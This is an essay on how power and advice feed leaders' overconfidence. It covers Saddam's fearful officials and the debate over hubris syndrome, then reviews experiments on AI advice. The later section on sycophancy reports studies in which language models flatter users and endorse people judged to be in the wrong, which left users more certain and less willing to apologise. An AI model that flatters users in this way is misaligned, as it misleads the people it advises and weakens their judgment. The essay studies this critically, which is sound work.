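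Asking more people can make this worse. If five officers separately tell him the army is ready, and he thinks h is 0.9, he will be more than 99.9% sure that it is. If h is really 0.1, he should be only about 63% sure. To correct for his officers' fear, he would have to know how frightened they are, and they are unlikely to tell him. If he works out that they are lying, he won't be fooled, but he will have little besides his own hunches to judge by.

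Saddam Hussein's government is a well-documented example because American researchers studied its captured records and interviewed its ministers and generals after the 2003 invasion. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (Woods et al., 2006), which published the results, reports that in 1982, at a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for frank advice. The health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim, suggested that he step down temporarily and return once there was peace. Saddam had him killed, and the other ministers agreed that Saddam should stay.

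Years later, Saddam ordered weapons that Iraq could not build. The officials in charge told him they could build them, then faked plans and designs to show him progress. At the end of March 2003, when American tanks were about a hundred miles from Baghdad, his government told its diplomats that Iraq was winning.

Fear explains only part of what went wrong. In early April a Republican Guard commander, Raad al-Hamdani, correctly warned a meeting of senior officials that the main American attack was coming from the south. The defence minister passed on Saddam's view that this was a trick and that the real attack would come from the west, through Jordan. After two decades of hearing whatever seemed safest to tell him, Saddam may have had no good way to recognise a true report, or he may have become too sure of his own theories to care. Killing the health minister had also helped Saddam by discouraging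 anyone else from suggesting that he step down, and he held on to power for another 21 years.

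## Hubris syndrome in presidents and prime ministers

Frightened officials can mislead a ruler of sound mind. David Owen, a neurologist who was Britain's foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, thinks power can also change the ruler's personality, even in democracies, where officials don't risk death by reporting bad news. In 2009 he and Jonathan Davidson, a professor of psychiatry at Duke University, published *Hubris syndrome: An acquired personality disorder?* in the medical journal *Brain*. They argued that some leaders develop a personality disorder after holding great power for years, especially when they have been very successful and face few constraints.

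### Fourteen features

Owen and Davidson studied the lives and medical histories of American presidents and British prime ministers from the previous hundred years. They didn't examine any of them as patients. They looked for 14 features, which the psychiatrist Gerald Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, lists. Nine of these overlap with the official criteria for narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic personality disorder. The leader:

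- sees the world as a place to win glory by using power
- acts mainly to improve his own image
- cares far too much about how things look
- talks as if he had a sacred mission
- has far too much confidence in himself
- openly despises other people
- thinks he answers only to history or God
- loses touch with reality
- makes a mess of policies because he ignores the practical details

Owen and Davidson considered the other five unique to hubris syndrome. The leader:

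- treats himself and his country as the same thing
- says "we" when he means "I", as monarchs do
- feels certain that history or God will prove him right
- is restless, reckless and impulsive
- feels so sure that a plan is morally right that he ignores its cost, practicality and likely results

A leader meets the criteria for hubris syndrome if he has at least three of the 14 features, including at least one that is unique to the syndrome. The features must appear after he has held substantial power for some time, and they usually fade once he loses it. Owen told The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that the syndrome affects only people who have no mental illness and whose personalities could previously have passed for normal.

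This rules out leaders whose behaviour has another medical explanation. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Anthony Eden had repeated fevers from a damaged bile duct and was taking pills that combined an amphetamine with a barbiturate. Lyndon Johnson had deep depressions, and some psychiatrists think he also had hypomania, a milder form of mania. *Environmentally induced narcissism*, a Carlat Report podcast for psychiatrists, warns that hypomania can look like hubris syndrome.

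Owen and Davidson judged that five leaders had the syndrome: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. Eighteen presidents and about as many prime ministers held office in that century, so they judged roughly one leader in seven to have it.

Owen (2011), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, defines a syndrome as a collection of symptoms that occur together more often than apart. Finding five cases of hubris syndrome doesn't show that its symptoms occur together this often. The rule for identifying it requires at least three features, including at least one of the unique ones. If each feature appeared in one leader in ten, independently of the others, about 12.7% of leaders would meet the rule by chance, close to the proportion that Owen and Davidson found. If each appeared in one leader in five, 47% would. Chance would be a poor explanation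 for a leader with ten or twelve features, but the rule can be met with only three.

Some features also overlap so much that a single remark could count as evidence for two. In a 2006 television interview about Iraq, Blair said that other people would judge his decision, and that for a believer God would judge it too. A rater could take this to mean both that he thought he answered only to God and that he expected God to prove him right. But a religious person might also say this because he knows he could be wrong.

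### Margaret Thatcher

Owen said in an interview with The Conversation, *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, that "Thatcher was not always hubristic" and that everyone involved with her noticed a change after she had been in power for several years. He thinks the syndrome had fully emerged by 30 October 1990. That afternoon Thatcher read the House of Commons a dry statement about a European summit, then took questions and shouted "No! No! No!" at the idea of giving European institutions more power. Owen, watching from the opposition benches, thought she was on an emotional high. She decided to resign within weeks.

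A rater might count this as impulsiveness, but prime ministers often shout in the Commons. Her position also wasn't a sudden whim, since her written statement had already withheld Britain's agreement to new powers for the European Parliament. Her party was deeply divided over Europe, and she may have wanted to rally the members who agreed with her.

The best-known evidence that Margaret Thatcher used the royal "we" is her announcement, when her first grandchild was born, that "We have become a grandmother." The remark became a famous example of her hubris, but Brown and James (2025), in *The Self-Magnification of British Leaders*, suggest a different explanation. In August 1981 her advisers sent her a memorandum telling her to say "we" instead of "I" when she talked about the government's achievements. Brown and James think she sometimes applied this advice too broadly.

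The same memorandum said that she "broke every rule of good leadership". This could be evidence of contempt for others, but she had been prime minister for only a little over two years, so it doesn't fit well with a change that took several years. She also had a political reason to treat colleagues harshly, since many of her ministers opposed her economic policy.

The historian Hennessy (1996) said in a lecture that Margaret Thatcher often claimed to have "changed everything". Her claim exaggerated something true, even if it sounds like glory-seeking. Brown and James rank her governments and Clement Attlee's as the two that made the biggest political and economic difference to postwar Britain.

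The poll tax, a flat-rate local tax that led to a riot in London in 1990, is the most obvious case of a plan whose drawbacks Thatcher seemed to ignore. However, it had been in the manifesto on which her party won the 1987 election. Critics had also predicted disaster from her earlier policies, and she had still won three elections in a row, so she had some reason to think they were wrong again.

Thatcher may have changed even if these political explanations are correct. People who worked with her for years may have noticed something that doesn't appear in any transcript. But by late 1990 many of her MPs thought she would lose them the next election, and those who removed her had a motive to say that she had become impossible to work with.

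### Selten's narrower definition

Two psychiatrists could read this account of Thatcher and disagree about almost every feature. In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, Selten (2023) proposes a simpler definition, partly because some of the original criteria combine several symptoms. He points out that 12 of the 14 criteria involve grandiosity, the belief that one is superior to others and entitled to special treatment.

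His version requires a change in personality that lasts at least three months and begins after the person gains considerable power or has overwhelming success. Apart from starting late, the change must meet the usual criteria for a personality disorder. The person must show grandiosity and at least one form of disinhibition: impulsivity, irresponsibility, recklessness or lack of planning. No other disorder or illness may account for the change.

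Selten requires disinhibition because he thinks arrogant people do little harm without it. A prime minister who despises her colleagues, fusses over her image and says "we" instead of "I" would qualify under Owen and Davidson's rule, but under Selten's only if she also acted rashly. To apply Selten's rule to Thatcher, a rater would have to decide whether the poll tax was reckless or just unpopular. Selten also allows the diagnosis in people who already had a personality disorder, whereas Owen restricts it to people who seemed normal before.

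With either definition, experts might still disagree about who has the syndrome. Psychiatrists usually test for agreement by having several observers attend the same interview, but Selten admits that they can't do so here because leaders with the syndrome are very unlikely to cooperate. He also accepts that a syndrome doesn't deserve scientific status if experts can't agree on who has it.

Raters could work from written records instead, but they might seem to agree more than they really did. If two raters each picked five of 36 leaders at random, they would agree about 76% of them on average, mostly because both would leave most leaders out. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

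kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters had three of their five names in common, they would agree about 32 of the 36 leaders, or 89%. But they would be expected to agree about 76% by chance, so kappa would be only (0.89 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Raters could easily disagree about Richard Nixon. Gerald Russell, drawing on Owen's 2008 book, describes strong evidence of hubris syndrome in Nixon, especially after his re-election, yet Nixon isn't one of the five leaders with the syndrome in the 2009 paper. He misused alcohol and suffered from anxiety and depression, so whether he qualifies may depend on how strictly a rater applies the exclusions.

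Selten suggests two ways to collect better evidence. Researchers could follow very successful young politicians and businesspeople who agree to take part, or a group of experts could watch heads of government who have been in office for more than eight or ten years. Following people from early in their careers would be much more useful, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

### Signs of hubris in speech

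Researchers can study a leader's public speech even if the leader refuses to see a psychiatrist. In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2014), Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues compared the speech of Thatcher and Blair with that of John Major, whom they considered free of the syndrome. They used transcripts of Prime Minister's Questions, in which members of parliament question the prime minister. Owen was one of the paper's four authors, so this wasn't an independent test of his idea.

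According to Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013), which carried the university's press release, the possible signs included "I" and "me", words such as "sure" and "certain", and references to God or history. The researchers also looked for the royal "we". They thought that recklessness might make speech less predictable, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

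entropy = −Σ (p × log₂ p)

In the simplest version, p is one word's share of a speech, and Σ means adding up the results for all the words. A person who used only four words, all equally often, would have an entropy of 2, and someone who used eight would have an entropy of 3.

The entropy of all three prime ministers' speech rose and fell. Thatcher's and Blair's rose consistently during the periods when they were supposedly hubristic. "I", "me" and "sure" were among the words whose use increased most during Blair's time in office. "We shall" and "duties" became rarer in Thatcher's and Blair's speech, but not in Major's. (According to the press release, "we shall" became more common, which contradicts the paper's abstract.) Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major ever did.

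That difference was there throughout their time in office, including the early months, when on Owen's account neither had the syndrome yet, so it looks more like a difference between people than an effect of power. The increase in "I" and "me" in Blair's speech is also hard to reconcile with the royal "we". If more "we" and more "I" can both be signs of hubris, a leader whose pronouns change at all is likely to show one of them.

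The topics prime ministers were asked about changed too. Marginal Revolution's *New markers of political and managerial hubris* (2013) quotes the journalist Gillian Tett, who reported that the markers rose especially sharply after the Falklands war for Thatcher and the Iraq war for Blair. A prime minister who has taken the country to war has to answer for it week after week, and will probably say "I am sure" more often than when the questions were about hospital waiting lists, even if their personality has not changed. Researchers could test this by comparing early and late answers to questions on the same subject.

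*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* looked for the same change in another language. Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022) studied 454 short replies and remarks by four Hungarian prime ministers, choosing ones that the speakers probably hadn't prepared. Hungarian verb endings show whether the speaker means "I" or "we", so the researchers counted those as well as pronouns. Two of the prime ministers, Ferenc Gyurcsány and Viktor Orbán, served more than one term in the period. The table shows what percentage of their first-person forms were plural:

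| | First term | Second term | Third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyurcsány, pronouns | 23% | 54% | |
| Gyurcsány, verb endings | 30% | 45% | |
| Orbán, pronouns | 42% | 57% | 54% |
| Orbán, verb endings | 32% | 46% | 40% |

Magyari and colleagues think the increases probably reflect growing hubris after re-election. Gyurcsány's first figure comes from only 26 pronouns, about six of them plural, but the several hundred verb endings show the same pattern, so the change is probably real. Its cause is less clear. Orbán's second term began after eight years out of office and with a two-thirds majority in parliament. A prime minister with so many members behind him has more occasion to say "we" when he means his party.

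Magyari and colleagues acknowledge that high-status people generally use "we" more, possibly because they think more about the group, but they point out that in earlier studies hubristic leaders used it more than other leaders of similar rank. For prime ministers, though, that evidence comes from comparing Thatcher and Blair with Major.

Brown and James measured something closer to self-importance. They counted claims to have personally decided policy, such as "I decided", in prime ministers' speeches to their party conferences from 1946 to 2024. These claims became more common after Thatcher, and the biggest jump came with Major, whom Garrard and colleagues had used as their example of a leader without hubris. Liz Truss scored highest but was in office for only 49 days, so years in power can't explain her score. Later prime ministers may have talked this way because the public and the press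 had come to expect it.

Counting uses of "I" without reading the context can also mislead. Brown and James give an example from 1967, when Harold Wilson used the word seven times in a few lines while explaining that he couldn't tell Labour councillors what to do.

Garrard had earlier studied Wilson for signs of dementia and attributed changes in his speech to cognitive decline (University of Southampton, *Changing language in Harold Wilson's Commons speeches indicates cognitive deterioration*, 2008). But Brown and James say that Wilson was more relaxed in his last years as prime minister and had already decided to retire, which might also have changed his speech. We can't tell from a change in someone's words alone whether the cause was illness, hubris or a change of mood.

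In *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022) tested machine learning on the speech of chief executives. Selten thinks the results suggest that a program can tell hubristic speech from other speech. But if people label the training examples by the speakers' reputations, the program will learn to recognise speakers who are reputed to be hubristic, whether or not they are.

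### Judging leaders by how they ended

Owen and Davidson knew how each leader's time in office had turned out. Chamberlain is famous for failing to appease Hitler, and Thatcher's own MPs forced her out. Although Owen and Davidson looked at a whole century of leaders instead of starting from a list of failures, knowing the outcomes may still have affected which leaders seemed hubristic to them.

In May 1940 Winston Churchill rejected his foreign secretary's suggestion that Britain explore peace terms, with enormous confidence and a strong sense of history. If Britain had then lost the war, he would look like a textbook case of hubris. Suppose ten leaders ignore advice and gamble, and five succeed. If historians call the successful leaders visionary and the others hubristic, hubris will seem to end in disaster every time, even though the same behavior succeeded in half the cases.

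Reputations can change quickly after a leader falls. Hennessy described an "Ozymandias syndrome", in which commentators tear down once-mighty leaders, and gave an example from April 1991, five months after Thatcher resigned. The case against Lloyd George has a similar weakness. Gerald Russell describes a conciliatory wartime leader who later became arrogant, started to run the government like a president and interfered in other ministers' work, which is consistent with an acquired change. But Russell's account quotes the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook, who wrote four decades later that Lloyd George's "virtues turned to failings". Observers can judge the same habits more harshly when a leader is losing his coalition than when he was winning a war.

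Owen admits that his accounts of Bush and Blair lack historical distance, and Gerald Russell left both men out of his discussion for that reason. A better method would be to give raters only diaries, letters and minutes that people wrote before they knew the outcome.

### Narcissism, medicine and politics

Seven of the 14 features are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, so the syndrome may be narcissism in people who have become powerful enough for everyone to notice it. Owen replies, in part, that leaders would hate being called narcissists but would mind "hubris" less. That may be a good reason to choose the word, but it doesn't show that the conditions differ. He has also written that it doesn't really matter whether hubris syndrome is a separate diagnosis or a type of narcissism.

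Selten replies more convincingly that personality disorders start in adolescence or early adulthood, while hubris syndrome starts much later. He also thinks people with exaggerated pride and contempt for others would struggle to win elections. But dominant people often rise because they seem competent, and an ambitious politician may hide his contempt until he no longer needs votes. As with business leaders, we need evidence from before they gained power to tell whether power changed them or they already had these traits. The 2025 article *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* finds that the precise relationship between hubris and narcissism remains unsettled.

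Other critics object to treating a political problem as a medical one. Gerald Russell quotes MacSuibhne's view that out-of-control leaders are a political problem and that calling this a disease is "simply an error". The psychiatrist Simon Wessely warned against using diagnostic terms as insults for people whose behaviour is difficult or dangerous, and asked whether Owen's more telling insights came from him as a doctor or as a politician.

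Gerald Russell answers that Owen avoids calling hubris syndrome a disease, and that psychiatrists already diagnose many conditions milder than psychosis. He also suggests dropping the long checklist and asking whether a person in power has started to make unwise, risky decisions that harm the people he represents. Raters would have to keep their own politics out of this judgment, which would be hard with a decision like the invasion of Iraq. Owen welcomes the suggestion and says he lacks psychiatric experience.

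Recent work puts more weight on causes outside the leader's personality. *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026) reviews a book of essays in which Dennis Tourish argues that researchers have focused on the flaws of individual business leaders and overlooked how organisations encourage hubris. Mirko Canevaro points out in the same book that elites in ancient Greece accused their social inferiors of hubris for not staying in their place. An accusation of hubris can therefore be a way to control people, and a leader's opponents could use the medical term as a more respectable insult.

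The book also contains a new biological theory. *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025), by Trevor Robbins, suggests that the chronic stress of leadership depletes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, which carry signals in the brain. In people with certain temperaments, this might disturb the parts of the prefrontal cortex that control decisions. This is still a hypothesis. If stress is enough to cause the syndrome, overworked people with little power should develop it too, and time off might help a leader more than losing office would.

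### Term limits and toe-holders

Owen and Davidson put most of their hope in political systems, such as the two-term limit for American presidents, according to The Psychologist. Selten goes further and wants a worldwide ban on leaders holding power for more than eight years. He thinks leaders in office for more than eight or ten years are at very high risk, but he doesn't compare countries with and without term limits.

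The five leaders in the 2009 paper are poor evidence for an eight-year limit. Lloyd George was prime minister for six years and Chamberlain for three, while Bush served exactly eight. Blair served ten, but he joined the invasion of Iraq in his sixth year, and Owen dates the change in Blair's personality to the Kosovo war, which began in Blair's second year. Only Thatcher would have had to leave before the events of 1990 that made her an example. A limit can also weaken the safeguard of elections, because a leader in her final term no longer has to win over voters.

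Another possible safeguard is someone close to the leader who will tell him when he is behaving badly. Owen calls such a person a "toe-holder", a term Louis Howe used for his role as an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt. Useem's article in *The Atlantic* gives Clementine Churchill as another example. In June 1940 she wrote to her husband that he had become less kind, and warned him that if he treated his subordinates with contempt, they would stop bringing him ideas.

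The evidence that toe-holders work is mostly stories like these. Howe died in April 1936, and ten months later Roosevelt announced his plan to add judges to the Supreme Court, which became one of his worst political defeats. Howe might have talked him out of it. But Roosevelt had just won re-election by a landslide, which could have made him overconfident even with Howe beside him. A government could test whether toe-holders help by offering trained critics to a randomly chosen half of its new mayors and later comparing the two groups' forecasts and decisions.

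John F. Kennedy's presidency shows that powerful leaders can still listen, and suggests that how they organise advice could matter. In April 1961 Kennedy oversaw the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. During the missile crisis 18 months later, he set up a special committee and followed its advice, choosing a naval blockade over air strikes. Owen credits much of the improvement to better medical treatment, since a new doctor had cut back Kennedy's amphetamines and steroids. Kennedy may also have learned from his mistake.

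A critic who depends on the leader for his job may find it hard to keep criticising. Brown and James note that prime ministers' unelected aides are usually the keenest to expand the prime minister's powers, because they gain the most from it. Ministers with their own standing are freer to refuse. Under American pressure to send troops to Vietnam, Wilson raised a possible change of policy with his defence secretary, Denis Healey. Healey replied "Absolutely not!" and Wilson let the matter drop.

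Colleagues can also limit the damage without changing the leader's mind. President Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, became so worried about Nixon's mental stability that he told the military chiefs to consult him before carrying out the president's military orders.

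## Experiments on people who use AI

Researchers have run many experiments on how AI advice affects people's confidence, though mostly with ordinary volunteers rather than leaders. Participants often accepted wrong answers, and the models often agreed with people who were in the wrong. A leader may therefore not get more honest advice from an AI model than from a nervous official, even though the model has no job to lose.

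### Higher scores and the same overconfidence

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people know how well they have done when ChatGPT helps them. Participants answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions of the kind American law schools use to select students. Those with AI had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. It ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now two and a half years old and much weaker than current models.

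In the first experiment, 246 people with ChatGPT got 13.0 questions right on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. The ChatGPT users thought they had got 16.5. In the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment and also tested people without AI:

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
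|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Questions they thought they had right | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Aalto University titled its news release about the research *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but the second experiment doesn't support that claim. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their estimates of their scores by 3.5, so they overestimated themselves about as much as people without it. AI users did seem more overconfident in the first experiment, but the comparison group came from a different study.

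The ChatGPT users may have been wrong mainly about how well ChatGPT would do. In the first experiment, they thought it would have got 17.7 questions right by itself, but it averaged 13.7. They correctly thought they had done slightly worse than it would have alone. These numbers may not hold for current models on the same test, because people who copied answers from a model that got nearly every question right would have little room to overestimate their scores.

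ChatGPT users were also more confident about individual answers, including wrong ones. In the second experiment, they rated their confidence at 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong, compared with 78 and 73 for people without AI. Both groups were about equally bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Most users asked ChatGPT only once per question, often by pasting the question in, so they had little besides a single reply to judge the answer by.

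People who do badly on a test usually overestimate themselves more than people who do well, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. The effect was weaker among ChatGPT users and disappeared in the researchers' statistical model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, because some of the competence is the system's. The quality of the work is therefore a poor guide to the novice's own ability. Fernandes and colleagues think ChatGPT may have made people more equal in skill without making any of them more aware of how they were doing.

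People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their test scores more, though they did no better on the test. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, overstated this finding in telling Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimated, and someone who exaggerates her knowledge of AI may also exaggerate her test score, whether or not she used ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues could have checked this by giving the AI literacy questionnaire to the group without AI, but they didn't.

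### When the AI is wrong

People can't easily tell when an AI model has made a mistake. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

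In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave had 121 people answer questions alone and let 238 others consult GPT-4o. They had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 46% right. People with access to the AI got 71% right when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to.

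On average across the two kinds of question, people with AI got about 51% right, 5 points more than people working alone. Their confidence was 12 points higher, at 77% compared with 65%, so the AI raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Those who happened to get more questions with wrong AI answers weren't reliably less confident.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately picked questions that AI was likely to get wrong, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always did. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, often got five of the six right,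 so the experiments don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Only one of the experiments measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the groups with no money at stake. In a later experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one:

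| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

These figures imply that, over the six questions, people without AI lost about 3 cents each and people with AI lost about 36 cents. They could have lost nothing by declining every question. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and it had much the same effect.

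Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who had asked chatbots about films before may have got mostly right answers and could reasonably expect another. A confidence of 76 would be about right for a model that was correct three times in four. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people often fail to notice when a source they expect to be reliable isn't, but weaker evidence that people trust AI too much in general. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an AI that was usually right. Still, some participants must have given up right answers for wrong ones, since people with AI answered more questions and got fewer right.

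### Too little advice and too much

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on power. People who felt powerful moved only about a fifth of the way towards another person's estimate, whereas AI users often adopted the AI's answer outright.

The experiments' designs may explain part of the difference. In the experiments on power, participants committed to an estimate before they saw anyone else's. Participants with AI could consult it before they had formed a view, and many people have no view on questions such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. A fair comparison would give everyone the same advice at the same point and change only whether it seemed to come from a person or a machine.

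People can also underuse or overuse advice because of the same mistake, misjudging how reliable somebody is. A person who underestimates her own errors will give advice too little weight, and one who underestimates her adviser's errors will give it too much.

Ignoring advice and trusting it too much can both make people too confident. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a new product will sell. A colleague with equally good judgment and separate information is 80% sure that it won't. If success and failure were equally likely to begin with, the two opinions cancel out and she should be 50% sure. If she ignores her colleague, she stays at 80%. Another manager has no idea whether the product will sell, so he asks a chatbot, which tells him that it definitely will. If the chatbot is right about such things 60% of the time, he should be 60% sure, but if he thinks it is right 90% of the time, he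 will be 90% sure. Like the first manager, he is then 30 points too confident.

The same person could make both mistakes. A chief executive might dismiss her finance director's doubts and then believe a chatbot that tells her the plan is excellent. The weight on advice wouldn't detect the second mistake if the chatbot repeated her own estimate, because she could trust it completely and become more confident without changing that estimate.

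### Models that agree with their users

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 family, so the rates may be different for newer models. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed what they had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. (This seems to mean 48 percentage points, since humans did so 39% of the time and the results show the models' difference from that baseline.)

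Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

A user should therefore learn little from a model's agreement. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that he was right in an argument with his sister. If a model agrees with everyone who is right and 51% of those who are wrong, its agreement should make him only 66% sure. If he assumes that it never agrees with people who are wrong, he will be certain. A ruler makes the same mistake when he assumes that his terrified officers are honest.

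Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to see how sycophancy affects people. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because participants had no memories of the dispute to weigh against the reply.

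In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, some participants thought that a person had written the reply. Their belief made no significant difference, so people may be no more vulnerable to flattery from a machine than from a human. But AI can provide flattery at any hour, which most people can't get from another person.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. AI could therefore make people worse at seeing other viewpoints just by leaving those viewpoints out, without making people feel powerful.

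These experiments compared supportive replies with less supportive ones but did not include a group that got no reply. The differences they found may therefore come from supportive replies making people surer of themselves, from the other replies making people doubt themselves, or from both. In the conversations about real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues had no independent verdict on who was right, so some of the people who became surer may have been correct.

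Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. They also made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy (overplacement). People became more certain because the chatbots gave them one-sided facts, but enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. If this is right, a company could stop its chatbot from complimenting users and still leave them just as overconfident.

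Chief executives who received more flattery from colleagues also tended to be more overconfident, but the flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the overconfidence. The chatbot experiments are better evidence that agreement makes people more sure of themselves, though they measured the effect after one conversation rather than years of praise.

Sycophancy may be hard to get rid of, because people like it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted the sycophantic models more, thought their replies were better and were more willing to use them again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make the models more sycophantic without meaning to.

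### Executives who asked ChatGPT

Most of these participants were members of the public, but *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) tested about 300 managers and executives. Each participant saw the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and predicted what it would be a month later. Half then discussed their forecast with peers and half asked ChatGPT, after which everyone could revise their forecast.

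The executives who asked ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. A summary of the study in Ethical Psychology (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured the executives who used it, and that peers' scepticism helped the other group.

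The executives may also have picked up the model's mistakes. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue. The models' forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow, like those of the financial executives in the Duke survey. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the researchers who ran the experiment on executives picked Nvidia because its price had risen so much. A model that extends trends would predict that the price would keep rising.

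Colleagues' mistakes also partly cancel out, but executives who all ask the same model are more likely to make the same mistake, and asking it again won't help much.

The evidence that ChatGPT made executives more optimistic is stronger than the evidence that it made them less accurate. Everyone predicted the price of one company's shares, so the optimists could have been more accurate if the price had jumped. The experiment also had no comparison group of people with less power, so it can't show whether executives are more or less easily misled by AI than their staff.

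### AI as a critic

Chatbots that disagree with people might correct the overconfidence that agreeable ones may cause. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that challenged people's political opinions made them less certain and less extreme. But people preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them more often. They also thought that the disagreeable chatbots were highly biased and the sycophantic ones were not, so a leader who wanted an impartial adviser might choose a sycophantic one by mistake.

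Making people less certain doesn't always improve their calibration, which is how well their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. A critic who lowers her confidence to 70% improves her calibration. If she had gotten 90 right, the same change would have made it worse. Political questions often have no agreed right answer, so an experiment that uses them can show that people became less certain but not that they became better calibrated.

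The executives who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate, but those peers were human. To test whether AI can have the same effect, researchers could ask people questions with known answers, then randomly assign a chatbot to support their answers, argue against them or stay silent. The critical chatbot would have to argue against right answers as well as wrong ones. Otherwise people could improve just by changing their answer whenever it objected, and the experiment would show only that people do better when told which of their answers are wrong.

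*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make people think more about their own performance, in an experiment with 704 people. The feedback reduced how much people relied on AI, but it didn't make them significantly better at predicting their scores on a final test. On average, people underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions out of six without AI, 0.53 with AI, and 0.60 when they had the feedback. Moore and Healy's explanation, that people underestimate themselves on easy tasks, might account for this if the test was easy. Whatever the reason, using AI doesn't make people overestimate themselves on every task.

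Paying people to be accurate has had more success. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment with 843 people, those who could win or lose money asked for AI advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. They still did much worse than people without AI. Shaw and Nave also paid people for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right, but wrong AI advice still made them less accurate. Leaders rarely get such quick feedback, since they may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

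### Does using AI make people feel powerful?

Fernandes and colleagues, Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues all measured people's confidence but not their sense of power, and a person can be sure of an answer without feeling powerful. Their participants also consulted a single chatbot, which is very different from directing a team of AI agents.

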